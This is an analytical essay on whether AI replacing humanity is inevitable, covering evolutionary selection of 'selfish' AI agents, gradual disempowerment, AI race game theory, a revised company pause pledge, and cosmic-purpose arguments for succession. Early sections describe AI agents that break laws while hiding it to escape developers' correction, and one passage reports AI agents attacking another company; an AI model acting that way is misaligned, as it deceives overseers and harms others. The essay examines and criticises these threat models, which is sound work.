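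Natural selection does not require genes. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet its three conditions, because companies will want different agents for different jobs, developers will build new agents from old ones, and customers will copy whatever works best. A new generation could take minutes instead of decades.

He expects the result to be selfish AI, meaning AI whose behavior spreads it at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. For example, one company might instruct its agents never to break the law, while a rival instructs its own never to get caught breaking it. The rival's agents have every option the lawful agents have, plus some illegal ones. If the illegal options are sometimes profitable, the rival grows and other companies copy its instructions.

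A small advantage is enough for lax agents to largely replace strict ones. If lax agents start as 1% of all agents and leave 10% more copies per generation than strict ones, they become the majority in the 49th generation and pass 99% in the 97th.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, also shows how people could stop this. It gives the change in the average value of a trait z from one generation to the next:

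Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes in the trait during copying. In the example, z is 1 for a lax agent and 0 for a strict one. If developers find and correct one in ten of the new lax agents each generation, then 100 lax agents leave 110 copies, of which 99 are still lax. The share of lax agents now shrinks toward zero, although selection still favors them.

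Hendrycks would answer that developers can correct only what they can detect. Lax agents that hide their behavior will escape correction and spread. Companies will also check less as months pass without a visible failure, and AI systems will eventually design their successors. These are reasons to expect the correction rate to fall, but the argument depends on how far it falls, since in the example it matters whether developers correct 8% of lax agents or 10%.

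Hendrycks's critics can also argue that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders have selected strongly for thousands of years and produced an animal that mostly obeys people. As long as customers, courts and insurers decide which AI systems get copied, selection may reward reliability. Hendrycks acknowledges that being useful helps an AI system spread, but so does appearing useful, and buyers often can't tell the difference. He also thinks that people will gradually leave the selecting to AI. He grants that people and AI systems together might at first decide better than AI alone, but compares including people later on to adding toddlers to a jury.

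Hendrycks writes that global and economic coordination could prevent the competition and thwart natural selection, though it would have to be unprecedented.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tries to take it. Economies and states now serve human interests fairly well because people steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, because these institutions need human work. Companies make what people want because people spend the money they earn by working. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy.

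If AI does the work more cheaply, this second support disappears and the first weakens, because a strike by workers whom nobody needs achieves nothing. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Ordinary competition drives each step. A company that insists on close human oversight makes slower decisions than its rivals and loses business to them. Successful companies then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. People might stay rich while losing influence over the economy, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can outbid them.

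Countries that live on oil or minerals offer some evidence. *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to the Mechanize essay, notes that governments in such countries tend to focus on controlling the resource instead of treating people well. But Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, has remained one. Institutions built before the money arrives can apparently last, at least while their officials are still human.

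Jedlička points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the scenario as a forecast, but Kulveit and colleagues mainly describe a danger that would arise if progress continued. Their most doubtful claim is that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", which holds only where competition is severe enough to remove those who resist.

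### Replacing workers or assisting them

Barnett and the other Mechanize founders apply the same logic to the design of AI. They consider the choice between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them a false one, though many people hope companies will choose the first. In their example, a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, so the number of cleaners limits how many rooms can be cleaned at once. A company with a thousand fully autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners. The founders conclude that, since the same applies to almost every job, AI that replaces workers will win.

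Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and takes an hour per room. A tool that costs $1 per room cuts the time to fifteen minutes, so an assisted room costs $6. A robot that does the whole job is more expensive than the assisted cleaner at $8 a room, but cheaper at $4. Better tools can't bring the price below the cost of the cleaner's remaining time, but the robot's price has no such limit. This gives the robot the advantage in the long run, though the argument assumes that the robot does the job as well and that customers don't care who does it. Hotel guests probably won't care, but parents choosing a nursery may. A law that requires a human doctor to sign each prescription also keeps some human time in the price, whatever the machine costs.

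Drago thinks there may be competitive alternatives to full automation. He argues that AI has weaknesses that human workers can make up for, and that people who fear losing their jobs will pay well for tools that keep them competitive. He calls this a countermarket. He adds that the few researchers who can advance the field could choose to build such tools. His precedent is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete on price with fossil fuels. Competition can select only from existing options, but people can add to them by funding new ones early.

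But a countermarket needs customers with money. Drago warns that if too many people lose their jobs first, tools for workers may never catch up. His proposal therefore has a limited time to work, and it is a less convincing answer to the claim that automation will win in the long run.

*Water Above the Ocean* concedes more to Mechanize but still rejects the conclusion. It answers the founders' image of a stream flowing into a valley by pointing out that much of the world's water is in clouds, lakes and glaciers, some of it miles above the sea. Likewise, Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. British colonial rule may have been certain to end, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. So even if full automation is certain, we have reason to care how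 it comes. The founders cannot excuse speeding it up by saying it would have come anyway, because speeding it up leaves less time to prepare.

### When competition does not bind

Competition removes a cautious company or country only under certain conditions, and there are at least four ways in which these can fail.

Competitive pressure may be weaker when there are few competitors. If hundreds of companies compete, some will take very little caution, and the others may have to follow. With only three, all of them may happen to be cautious, and each can watch the other two. Only a handful of companies now build the most advanced AI, though more may join as the methods get cheaper.

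Competitors may also have slack, which is room to do something costly and survive. Tokugawa Japan had slack because the sea made it hard to invade. A company with high profits can spend a tenth of its budget on safety, while one that barely covers its costs can't. *Water Above the Ocean* mentions the Amish, who live without much modern technology. They have slack because the United States protects them from invasion and lets them keep their land, which less efficient societies could not count on in feudal times. They are doing very well by the biologist's measure of fitness, since their numbers have roughly doubled every twenty years. But they have little influence over American technology companies, so a group can survive competition without changing where it leads everyone else.

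Agreements can suspend competition if somebody can enforce them, and a common authority can impose rules without agreement. In 1863 twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit child labor in their own industry. In the petition, which Karl Marx quotes in *Capital*, they deplored the practice but said that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent it. Parliament extended its factory laws to the potteries the following year. Competition had forced each firm to employ children for long hours until the same rule applied to all of them. No government has this authority over the whole world, a premise of Sutton's argument for succession.

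### Two games

Game theory helps distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In both, two developers each decide whether to hold back or race to build advanced AI, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is overall for each developer, with your result first.

The prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
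| You hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better by 1 whatever the developer believes its rival will do. Both developers race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if they both held back.

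The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each developer does best if both hold back. If a developer thinks her rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore better when p is greater than 2/3. A developer who is 90% sure that her rival will hold back should do the same, because holding back is worth 3.6 and racing is worth 2.9. If she is only 50% sure, she should race, because racing is worth 2.5 and holding back is worth 2.

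Suppose a famous scientist persuades both developers that the race is inevitable. In the stag hunt, each then expects the other to race, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 4. The scientist seems to have been right, but if she had persuaded them that both would hold back, that forecast would have come true too. In the prisoner's dilemma, her forecast of a race also comes true, but they would have raced whatever she told them. Believing that the race is inevitable can therefore cause it only in the stag hunt.

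Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect in education, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to do all translation within ten years has little reason to spend five years learning to translate. If enough students think so, language departments close, translators become scarce, and companies have to use AI even where people would have done the job better.

Cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder as more players join. Suppose one racer is enough to spoil the result for everyone who holds back, and each rival independently holds back with the same probability. Holding back is then the better choice only if that probability exceeds 67% with one rival, 82% with two, or 95.6% with nine. Ten developers who all want to hold back may therefore race because none of them can be that sure of each rival.

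The remedies differ too. Players in a stag hunt need reassurance, such as inspections that show each of them what the others are doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless by itself, since a player who knows that her rival will hold back still does better by racing. She needs a penalty for racing, and in this example a fine of more than 1 on whoever races makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.

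### Which game AI developers are in

A developer who is sure that her rivals have stopped will stop too if they are in a stag hunt, but will carry on and take the lead if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Her behavior in that situation would be better evidence of which game developers are in than public support for a treaty. Players of both games prefer holding back together to racing together, so both should welcome an enforced agreement.

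The Manhattan Project came close to such a test. Many of its physicists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. Their behavior fits a prisoner's dilemma better than a stag hunt, although the war with Japan was still going on and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union.

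No AI developer has faced such a clear test. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks, but this followed an attack by its own AI agents on another company, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to a rival's halt. Better evidence would be a verified halt by one leading company and a record of whether the others slowed down or hired its customers' engineers and sped up. Internal documents from before the halt would also help, because executives might give the same public reasons either way.

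Developers' beliefs about the danger also affect which game they are playing. An executive who expects the winner of the race to control what it builds may value winning alone at 4 and shared restraint at 3. If she comes to believe that nobody could control such a system, she will value winning alone less than shared restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt or something even safer. Safety research can therefore change the game by changing what developers believe.

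The two developers may also value the outcomes differently. If one of them has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, she will race. Once the other realizes this, he will race too, because racing then gives him a payoff of 2 instead of 0. He will race even if he only thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she has those payoffs.

### Anthropic's revised pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause AI development if its safeguards were inadequate, citing competition as one reason. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing increasingly powerful AI. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

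Anthropic changed its rule before any rival had driven it out of business, much as Dafoe's ministers act in advance when they study a neighbor's army. Its reasoning is easy to defend from its own position. If a company pauses while equally capable but less careful rivals carry on, the world gets the same technology from those rivals. A critic can answer that this pledge to be careful lapses when it is hardest to keep, which is when such a pledge matters most.

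The revision is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player would drop a promise to hold back as soon as she could, or a stag hunt, in which she would drop it once she lost confidence that the others would hold back too.

AI companies that promise to pause development can allow for competition by attaching a condition, and the wording of that condition matters. Suppose two leading companies are equally advanced, both prefer joint restraint, and each promises to pause only if it has a significant lead. Neither has a lead, so neither pauses. If each instead promised to pause whenever the other verifiably did the same, they could stop together.

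### Whether the players can become one agent

The games treat the number of players as fixed. Jan Kulveit challenges that assumption in his reply to the Mechanize essay, where he says humanity could become better coordinated. He describes a race between two groups of people. One builds technology for coordination and AI that strengthens human abilities, while the other builds technology that makes human labor worthless. He also thinks humanity's ability to act on shared intentions has already been growing.

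History partly supports this. Feudal lords once fought private wars, and kings and parliaments gradually stopped them. Parliament could restrain the Staffordshire potters, who could not restrain themselves individually, because it governed all of them. Competition helped produce these larger authorities, since a kingdom whose lords had stopped fighting each other could usually defeat one whose lords had not. Dafoe's mechanism therefore sometimes favors coordination.

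But humanity as a whole gets no such help, because it has no neighbor to compete with. People would have to take the last step for other reasons, such as fear of a shared danger. They may also be short of time, since European kings took centuries to suppress private war and many AI developers expect to reach their goal within a decade or two. A full world government may be unnecessary, because a few companies and two or three states might be enough to change how the competition works. If Kulveit and colleagues are right to expect AI to give states and companies more influence over what people believe, waiting could make it harder for people to organize against them.

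## Purpose in nature and history

Competition could push AI development forward without anyone aiming at the result, but some writers go further and claim that nature or history has been heading toward AI all along. This is a form of teleology, which explains a process by the purpose it serves. In *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, the theologian Marius Dorobantu (2021) calls one version the "midwife proposal". On this view, humanity's role in the cosmos is to bring a higher intelligence into the world and then make way for it.

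### Trends, functions and purposes

A trend is a change that continues in one direction for some time, and it can occur without a purpose. For example, the Colorado River has been deepening the Grand Canyon for millions of years, and we can expect it to continue while conditions stay the same, but the river does not flow in order to make a canyon.

A function is an effect that explains why something exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Animals have hearts because ancestors with better pumps left more offspring, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. Nobody had to intend this, but there had to be many animals whose hearts differed, and some had to reproduce more than others.

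A purpose is a goal that an agent has in mind and acts to achieve. A man who fills a kettle to make tea has a purpose, and if the kettle breaks he will look for a saucepan.

Everyday language blurs these differences, as when we say that water "wants" to run downhill, the heart is "for" pumping and the man "wants" tea. Measurements over time are enough to establish a trend, but a function like the heart's also requires a history of selection, and a purpose requires an agent.

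### Seven accounts of where history is heading

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and paleontologist, wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in the late 1930s, though it appeared only after his death in 1955. He believed that matter gains more of an inner life as its structure becomes more complex. In his account, life spread over the Earth, and then thought did. He expected human minds to draw together until they reached what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. Later writers told a similar story, but in theirs machines replace people, which Teilhard had not predicted.

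The American inventor Ray Kurzweil divides history into six epochs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the first four, information is stored in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth, people merge with their machines, and in the sixth the universe "wakes up". His law of accelerating returns holds that each stage provides better tools for creating the next, so progress speeds up. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the merger, which he calls the Singularity, in 2045. Intelligence would then spread outward and reorganize matter for computation. Dorobantu quotes him as calling this the "ultimate destiny" of the universe.

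The British scientist James Lovelock was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that the Earth and its living things together regulate the planet's conditions. In *Novacene* (2019) he picked out three turning points: photosynthesis let living things capture sunlight, steam engines turned stored sunlight into work, and machines that redesign themselves will turn sunlight into information. He expected these machines to think about 10,000 times faster than people and to keep us around, because living things help cool the planet as the Sun grows hotter. Dorobantu doubts this, since the dangerous heating is hundreds of millions of years away and the machines might find a better way to deal with it. They could also keep other living things and do without humans.

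Kevin Kelly calls the whole system of technology the "technium". He says it "wants" things such as greater complexity, diversity and efficiency, but he means that it tends toward them unconsciously, as a plant grows toward light. He thinks the structure of matter, the accidents of history and human choices all shape the technium.

Richard Sutton told Patel that AI marks one of "the four great stages of the universe". Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Life replicates, so parents can produce an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. Sutton thinks that people are now moving from replication to design, and that the AIs they design will design others. But making today's AI is closer to breeding than to design. Developers design a training process, but that process sets billions of numbers inside the model, and developers only partly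 understand the result.

In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must assemble itself from its enemy's resources. In less dramatic terms, profits pay for machines, the machines make more profits, and the cycle builds ever more capable technology whether or not people benefit. Land later called this "teleoplexy", combining teleology with complexity. Xenogothic's *How Green Was My Velocity* (2019) quotes a definition of accelerationism, the movement Land inspired, as a description of systems growing more complex in ways that only sometimes match human interests.

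Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is more cheerful. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its launch to a May 2022 tweet by a user calling himself Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that physics favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy (a measure of disorder). In their account, life does this well, and intelligence helps living things find more energy. They describe companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources. They also describe capitalism as a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land in a footnote. They want to follow the "will of the universe".

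| Account | What does the driving | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Teilhard | God, who draws creation toward himself | Purpose |
| Kurzweil | Each advance speeds up the next | Trend, which he also calls a destiny |
| Lovelock | Selection, in a cosmos that favors intelligence | Function for the Earth, purpose for the cosmos |
| Kelly | The structure of matter, past accidents and human choice | Trend |
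| Sutton | No single force; each stage makes the next possible | Trend |
| Land | Profits that pay for better machines | Purpose without a planner |
| Effective accelerationism | Flows of energy, then competition | Trend, which its founders call a will |

The function Lovelock proposes is questionable because planets do not reproduce. Biologists objected in the early 1980s that the Earth could not have evolved to regulate itself, since it had no competitors or offspring. Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a computer model in which black and white daisies absorb different amounts of sunlight and so keep a planet's temperature steady as its sun gets brighter. The model shows that regulation can arise without selection among planets. But if no history of selection explains the regulation, it is not a function in the sense above. Daisyworld also models only temperature regulation,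 which is very different from a planet producing AI to protect itself.

Land's account is harder to classify. A fire also feeds itself, by heating the fuel around it, and nobody thinks it has a goal. Markets seem more purposeful than fires because investors who meet an obstacle look for a way around it. But their aim is profit. If AI stopped being profitable, most would put their money elsewhere, so even if capital has something like a goal, that goal is not AI.

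These writers disagree about a great deal, but most of them rely on some version of the following argument:

1. Complexity or intelligence has risen throughout the history of the universe.
2. The whole rise has one cause.
3. AI is the next step.
4. AI is therefore what the process is for.

### Gould's wall

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould showed in *Full House* (1996) how life could become more complex on average without anything pushing it that way. Life began with very simple organisms, and nothing much simpler than a bacterium can stay alive by itself, so change can go a long way only toward greater complexity.

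Suppose a drunk man starts with his back against a wall. Each step is equally likely to take him one pace toward the wall or one pace away, except that when he is touching the wall he can only move away. After n steps his average distance from the wall is about √(2n/π) paces, or about 8 paces after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000, though nothing pushes him outward. If a thousand drunks did this, the farthest would usually be more than 300 paces away after 10,000 steps, and an observer who watched only him might conclude that he had a destination. But the drunks would still be packed most densely near the wall, much as most living things are still bacteria.

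Biologists can test whether there is also a push. A drunk who starts 500 paces from the wall will hardly ever reach it in 10,000 steps, so on average he will end up where he began. If something were pushing him outward, he would end up farther away. In the early 1990s the biologist Daniel McShea applied a test like this to mammal backbones, and found that they were about as likely to become simpler from ancestor to descendant as more complex. The same kind of test detected a push toward larger bodies in 1998, when John Alroy found that new species of North American fossil mammals were on average about 9% larger than older species in the same genus.

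Gould's point therefore makes a rise in complexity weaker evidence of a force behind it, but does not rule one out. Evolution may have pushed more strongly toward intelligence than toward backbones, since apes, crows and octopuses became intelligent separately. His point also has little bearing on technology, because engineers try to improve computers rather than change them at random, and customers prefer the better ones. People's purposes clearly drive the rise in computing power, and this need not have anything to do with how complex life evolved from bacteria.

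### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for a single accelerating process is a chart of milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the personal computer. He plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line, and the intervals between milestones shrink toward zero as they approach the present.

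A compiler can produce such a line without meaning to. Suppose she starts with an event 10 billion years ago and chooses each later event to be a third as old as the one before. Her twentieth event happened about nine years ago. Each interval is two-thirds of the age of the event before it, so her chart shows perfect acceleration whatever the events were. People remember recent history in much more detail than ancient history, so they tend to choose events in roughly this way. A scholar in 1500 might have ended his list with the compass, gunpowder and printing, and concluded that history was about to reach its climax.

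Kurzweil tried to avoid choosing the milestones himself by combining fifteen lists from other sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory. But the compilers all looked back from about the same date, so they could share the same bias.

His figures for how much computing a dollar buys are much better evidence, because they follow one quantity over about a century. They show a real and very fast trend. But the trend covers a tiny part of the history he wants to explain, and chip companies deliberately helped produce it by agreeing on roadmaps of the improvements they needed to make.

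Even if change were accelerating everywhere, that would not point to one cause. A rumor and a bacterial colony can both grow exponentially for different reasons. Gravity pulled dust together into stars, natural selection shaped animals, and engineers designed computers. Someone who thinks these are one process has to say what they have in common.

### What England's physics shows

Jezos and bayeslord do name a common cause, taken from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist then at MIT. England studies driven systems, in which something outside, such as light or shaking, keeps doing work on a collection of particles whose surroundings stay at a steady temperature.

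Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, start from an exact result by the physicist Gavin Crooks: the more heat a change releases into its surroundings, the less likely it is to run in reverse. They use it to compare two outcomes, II and III, that a system might reach from the same starting point:

ln(P_II / P_III) ≈ Δln Ω + ln(R_II / R_III) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

P is the probability of reaching an outcome in a given time, and Δ means the value for II minus the value for III. Four things affect which outcome is likelier:

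- Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disorder is an advantage.
- R is the probability of making the journey in reverse. It is high when the barriers along the way are low, which makes the forward journey easier too.
- Ψ is the average heat released on the way, divided by the temperature.
- Φ accounts for how much that heat varies from one journey to another.

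If two outcomes are equally disordered and equally likely to be reversed, the more likely outcome is the one that more reliably absorbs work and releases it as heat as it forms. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. It doesn't require reproduction or natural selection.

In their simplest model, a particle sits in the middle of three valleys, with a hill on each side, and random jolts occasionally knock it over one of the hills. At first the hills are the same height, so the particle is equally likely to go left or right. Then an outside force makes the left hill and the left valley rise and fall together. The particle tends to cross when the hill is low, and it releases heat as it drops into the lowered valley. If the hills are on average ten times as high as the typical thermal energy, the particle goes left about 27 times as often as right. A second model shows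 why the heat has to be reliable. When the particle can take either of two routes that rise and fall at opposite times, the force can help it back as well as forward, and much of the energy goes into moving it back and forth.

Perunov and colleagues also mention a simulated chemical mixture that came to vibrate in tune with the force driving it, and an experiment in which silver nanorods assembling under colored light came to match the light's frequency. These results suggest that the effect can occur in practice, but they concern particular mixtures, not the history of life.

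Whether the outcome that dissipates more is also more likely depends on the other terms. Suppose outcome II is ahead of III by 5 on dissipation but behind by 8 on the chance of reversal, with the rest equal. The total is −3, so II is only about one-twentieth as likely as III. In a real chemical system, calculating the chance of reversal usually requires studying the chemistry in detail, and by then the general principle adds little. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation still somewhat controversial. It points out that a path that absorbs work is more likely than its reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different path from the same start.

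England made modest claims in his scientific papers. *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (England, 2015) proposed a mechanism that "may be applicable" to many driven systems. A comment on the LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes his warning in the same paper that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A glass that absorbs sound well may shatter and then absorb much less. *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (Nautilus, 2016) reports that he avoids words like "consciousness" and "information" because he finds them too loaded.

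Jezos and bayeslord turn England's comparison between equally accessible outcomes into a claim that the universe "exponentially favors" outcomes that capture more energy. They then apply this claim to intelligence, companies and capitalism, although England derived no such results from his equation. The LessWrong post accepts England's derivation but rejects this use of it. The universe as a whole doesn't meet his conditions, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it does work on it. The Earth does, because it receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. But Mercury receives roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth and has no life.

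Black holes are a further problem for the view that the universe's purpose is to produce entropy. They hold vastly more entropy than all the stars, and matter that falls into one produces far more entropy than living things could ever produce from it, so black holes would serve that purpose better than life does. A defender can answer that life still spreads wherever it can find energy, which is plausible, but natural selection already explains that.

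If some cosmic cause favored intelligence, we might also expect to see signs of other civilizations, and astronomers have found none. Kurzweil and Lovelock both answer that humanity is the first. Dorobantu finds this extremely improbable in a universe primed for intelligence. He prefers the suggestion of Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that intelligent life is so rare that we may be alone in the observable universe. An intelligence that arose only once could still spread everywhere, but its spread would not show that producing intelligence was the universe's purpose.

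### From the next step to a purpose

These writers draw different predictions from much the same history, so that history does not settle what comes next. Teilhard expected human minds to unite, Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, and Lovelock expected machines to take over from us. Some Christian thinkers expect no further stage. Christopher Fisher, whom Dorobantu quotes, considers cosmic evolution complete because it has produced beings who can have a conscious relationship with God.

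Even if AI is the next step in a larger process, the earlier steps need not have happened for its sake. A process can have a result without having a purpose, as when a river reaches the sea. Creating AI is not humanity's biological function either, because natural selection favors traits only for effects they have already had. Intelligence spread among our ancestors because it helped them find food, cooperate and raise children, long before anyone could build a computer.

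The case for a function of this kind is even weaker for the cosmos as a whole, since there is no known population of competing universes. The physicist Lee Smolin has speculated that universes reproduce through black holes, each of which produces a new universe. If he were right, selection would favor universes that make many black holes, and intelligence might be a by-product.

Purpose requires an agent. Teilhard's account has one because he believed in God. AI developers also have purposes, but those purposes cannot explain why stars formed billions of years earlier. Kelly does not need an agent, because when he writes about what technology "wants" he means only its tendencies, but for the same reason he cannot say that AI is technology's purpose.

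### From direction to value

Many people base the approval claim on a direction they see in nature. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, Sutton writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, "in which case it should be embraced". He said much the same in Shanghai in September 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Mother Jones describes followers of e/acc as believing that faster innovation for profit is both inevitable and morally good.

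But a real direction may lead somewhere terrible. Astronomers are very confident that the Sun will grow hot enough over the next few billion years to kill everything on Earth, but that doesn't make the outcome good. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley argued in 1893 that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process, not on imitating it. One reader of the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about where her nutrients will go, that is no reason to withhold treatment.

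Like the founders of Mechanize, Jezos and bayeslord want people to speed the process up, so they too treat its speed as a choice. We cannot determine from physics alone which speed to choose. Some accelerationists answer that value systems compete too, and that those favoring growth will outlast the rest. This may be a good prediction of what people will believe, but it does not show that they will be right, since a cruel society can conquer a kind one.

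The notes also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem relating how fast natural selection raises average fitness to how much fitness varies. They conclude that regulation does harm by making a society more uniform. But fitness in the theorem means success in reproducing, and a virus can be very fit in that sense.

The claim that the universe's direction is good needs a further premise, such as that more intelligence makes the universe better. Sutton offers some support for this premise when he describes understanding intelligence as a great success for science and the humanities. But if more intelligence is good, it would be good even in a universe with no direction, so the account of stars and planets adds nothing to the argument. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel compared it to the Bolshevik Revolution, where a Russian unhappy with the tsar should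 still have asked what kind of change was coming before accepting it.

### The midwife and the view from the universe

Dorobantu thinks the midwife proposal resembles Christianity only on the surface. His main theological objection is that its goal is empty. In the work of the Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, people help to spiritualize the material world so that they can meet God through it in a relationship of love. Kurzweil and Lovelock want to fill the universe with intelligence, but Dorobantu asks what that intelligence would be for and what would happen once the universe was full. He also suspects them of being dissatisfied with humanity. Christians believe that God made people in his image and became human, which suggests that people are in a way enough, despite their limits. They can still rise above their nature, but through union with God rather than by enlarging themselves.

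Someone who doesn't believe in God will not find this goal any better justified. If the love between God and people can be worthwhile in itself, a defender of Lovelock can say the same of understanding the cosmos. Dorobantu's appeal to the second law of thermodynamics is also weak. Under that law, total disorder increases in an isolated system, but order can still grow in one part of the system while disorder grows more elsewhere, as happens when water freezes.

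Dorobantu's moral objections do not depend on theology. If filling the universe with intelligence is the highest goal, a person's life might matter only as far as it serves that goal, and refusing to merge with a machine would be wrong. Kurzweil and Lovelock do not draw these conclusions, but Dorobantu thinks some readers could. He adds that superintelligent machines might experience nothing, in which case filling a galaxy with them would benefit no one.

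Jezos and bayeslord reply that such "zombies" would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage compared with conscious beings. They give no evidence for this, and England's equation has no term for experience.

Their better reply is that critics put humans at the center of everything. Jezos and bayeslord expect human-centered ideas of intelligence to seem as mistaken one day as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that we would not exist if every earlier species had been able to stop its descendants from becoming different. Sutton likewise asks people to take "the point of view of the universe" and give up the feeling that we deserve to get our way because we were here first. He thinks we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in them.

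This view is partly right. If an AI could suffer and hope as we do, it would be hard to explain why its happiness should count for less because it ran on silicon. Anyone who thinks only humans matter has to explain why such an AI would not matter, and arguably why dogs do not.

People still count when moral concern is extended more widely. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from "the point of view of the universe", one individual's good matters no more than another's. On his view, the good of a living person counts as much as the equal good of an AI, so succession would have to be justified to the people who lose by it as well as to the AIs who gain. It is also doubtful that the midwife proposal escapes human-centeredness, since its defenders chose intelligence as the goal, and intelligence is the quality humans most admire in themselves.

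## Whether people can be instruments of a process

Musk's bootloader and Dorobantu's midwife are both metaphors for people as instruments. An instrument in the ordinary sense has a user with a purpose, such as a surgeon who uses a scalpel to remove a tumor. People can be instruments without knowing it, as when a smuggler hides drugs in a tourist's suitcase so that he carries them through customs. The tourist has his own reasons for traveling, but he also serves the smuggler's ends.

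Nobody can literally be the instrument of a process that has no mind. To use the builders of AI as instruments, evolution or technical progress would have to want something, and only an agent can do that. A religious believer may think that God uses people, and an engineer can certainly be her employer's instrument, but in both cases the user is an agent.

People can still be instruments in a weaker, functional sense. A person who helps something spread is its functional instrument if it has some of its features because those features got people or animals to spread it. Burdock, for example, has hooked burrs because plants whose burrs clung to passing animals spread their seeds more widely. A hiker who carries burrs home on his socks and throws them on the compost heap, where they sprout, is a functional instrument of the burdock, even though nobody used him. A pebble stuck in his boot also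 travels with him, but its shape has no such history, so he is merely a cause of its journey.

### Butler's bees

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the Erewhonians have destroyed nearly all their machines after reading a treatise called the Book of the Machines. The Book of the Machines responds to the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, it argues, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, just as people are part of the reproductive system of machines.

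Bees are functional instruments of clover. They get food, the clover gets pollinated, and selection favored flowers that attracted bees, although no bee or plant intended any of it. Something similar happens with machines. Buyers get useful work, and manufacturers copy the designs that sell, so many later cars are based on a successful one. But unlike bees, people intend much of this, because engineers study what sold last year and deliberately build more of it.

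Bees also cannot decide that there is enough clover, but Butler's treatise urges people to make that kind of decision about machines while they still can, and in the novel they do. The civil war that follows reportedly kills half the population. The machines' opponents use every known weapon and invent new ones, so even they have to keep improving machines until they win.

The novel also includes Butler's opposite view, that machines are extensions of the body. In a preface to the second edition, Butler denied that he had meant to ridicule Darwin and called his machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". Some readers read the book as a denial that people are responsible for their actions. Butler answered that anyone who denies this is "an enemy who deserves no quarter".

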